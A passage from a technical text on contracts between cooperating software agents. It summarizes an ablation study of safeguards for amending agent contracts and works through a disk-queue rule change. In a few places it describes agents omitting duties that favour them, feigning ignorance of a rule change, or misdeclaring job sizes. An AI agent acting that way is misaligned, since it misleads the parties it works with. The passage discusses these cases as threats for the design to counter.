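Ledgers of this kind cover what an agent may do, but an amendment can also omit what the agents owe each other. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer, a supplier and a logistics company whose agents have to reschedule a delivery because a road has closed. The buyer owes payment once it has accepted the goods. Because that payment isn't due yet, an agent drafting the new schedule may easily leave it out.

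In their scheme, a contract has numbered versions that nobody can edit. An amendment consists of a new version and a list that settles every outstanding duty in one of five ways:

| Settlement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Carry | The duty continues unchanged in the new version |
| Discharge | The debtor has done what it owed |
| Excuse | An exception in the contract applies |
| Breach | The record shows the duty as violated |
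| Waive | The party with the claim gives it up |

The program that runs the contract uses its own record to list the duties that need settling, so leaving a duty out of a draft doesn't remove it from the list. Every affected company then confirms one hash of the new text and the settlements together. Changing any word invalidates the confirmations. The old version stays in force until the program switches to the new one in a single step, or indefinitely if the parties never agree.

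Wang and colleagues tested the parts of this scheme by removing them one at a time. Agents running on a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, worked through simulated contracts. For each part, the researchers ran 50 ordinary cases and 50 with a trap, such as an easily overlooked duty, both with and without that part. A run counted as correct if the final record showed every duty settled as the case required.

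| Part removed | Correct on trap cases with it | Correct on trap cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of duties comes from the program's own record | 37 of 50 (74%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| The list includes duties whose condition hasn't come about | 1 of 50 (2%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The difference in the first row is far too large to be chance. Both versions got 30 of the 50 ordinary cases right, so the safeguard helped where it should without reducing accuracy on those cases. But in a small follow-up with full records, both versions got nine of ten trap cases right.

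In the second row, the version without the safeguard did better, although the safeguard should protect the buyer's payment. The records of that test left out the details of the agents' actions, so the reason can't be determined from them. A follow-up on new cases found a fault in the test itself. The agents asked the buyer to confirm a new freight charge, but most of their drafts named the logistics company as the party entitled to the money. The program rejected the mismatch, and the agents couldn't correct their mistake because the simulated companies issued each confirmation only once. All 40 runs in the follow-up failed, with and without the safeguard. This fault explains why both versions did badly, but not why the one without the safeguard did better.

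Another comparison weakens the first result somewhat. A version without the program's own list and three other safeguards got 41 of 50 trap cases right, while the full version got 30. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the full set of safeguards helps these agents. A safeguard that rejects a faulty draft is useful only if the agent can then write a better one, so the reasons for a rejection should include the missing duty and the settlements the agent may choose from.

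### Changing the queue while P waits

Suppose the agreement for the disk is first come, first served. Q has the disk until time 30. At time 4, P requests it for a two-hour copy. At time 6, Q proposes version 2 of the agreement, under which K serves the smallest job first.

K's record contains three outstanding duties at that moment:

| Duty | Condition | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| K lets Q use the disk until 30 | None | Carry |
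| Q returns the disk by 30 | None | Carry |
| K gives P the next grant | The disk becomes free | Open |

The third is easy to miss because P has no access yet and K has nothing to do until the disk is free. Q would also gain from leaving it out. If Q's draft lists only the first two, the draft fails the check against the record.

The parties can settle K's duty to P in several ways. They can carry it over, so that P goes next whatever the size of its job. They can delay version 2 until K has granted the disk to P. P can waive its place, perhaps in return for something. Or K can break its promise and do whatever version 1 prescribes for a breach. K isn't excused, because version 1 has no exception for a change of rules. If the agreement let a majority amend it, K and Q could adopt version 2 against P's vote, but only P could waive P's claim.

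If they carry it over, version 2 still can't rank P's request, because version 1 didn't require requests to include the size of the job. A rule change has to turn every possible state of the old transition system into a state of the new one, filling in any values that the old one didn't record. Here the simplest translation is to mark P's request as first in line.

| Time | Act | Version in force |
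|---|---|---|
| 4 | P requests the disk | 1 |
| 6 | Q proposes version 2 without P's claim, and the check refuses it | 1 |
| 8 | Q proposes it again, with P's claim carried over | 1 |
| 9 to 10 | K, P and Q sign the hash of version 2 and the three settlements | 1 |
| 11 | K signs a numbered act that puts version 2 into force | 2 |
| 18 | Q returns the disk | 2 |
| 19 | Q requests it again for a five-minute job | 2 |
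| 20 | K grants the disk to P | 2 |

If the settlements are left out of the record, the grant at 20 looks like a violation, because Q's job is much smaller. The signed record therefore has to include the settlements, and each act should name the version of the rules it relies on, so that anyone who later computes the violations can apply the right rules to each act.

A request can also be in transit when the rules change. Suppose P signed its request under version 1, but the request reached K only at 12. Because K alone grants the disk, the order of entries in K's own numbered chain can determine which version applies, in this case version 2. If the version P named decided this instead, an agent could claim an old place in the queue by pretending not to have heard of the change. When many programs apply the rules, they may not all switch at once. Artikis cites work by Serban and Minsky on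 changing the law in a group where every agent has its own controller. For a while, some controllers follow the old law and others the new one.

Version 2 has two weaknesses. First, an agent can claim that a long job is short, the same trick that ruled out three of the 24 versions. K can counter this by granting a lease only for the length of the declared job. Second, if Q keeps asking for five-minute jobs, P's next two-hour copy may never start. Before signing, the parties should add a limit, such as letting K pass over a request at most three times, and rerun the starvation checks on the new text.
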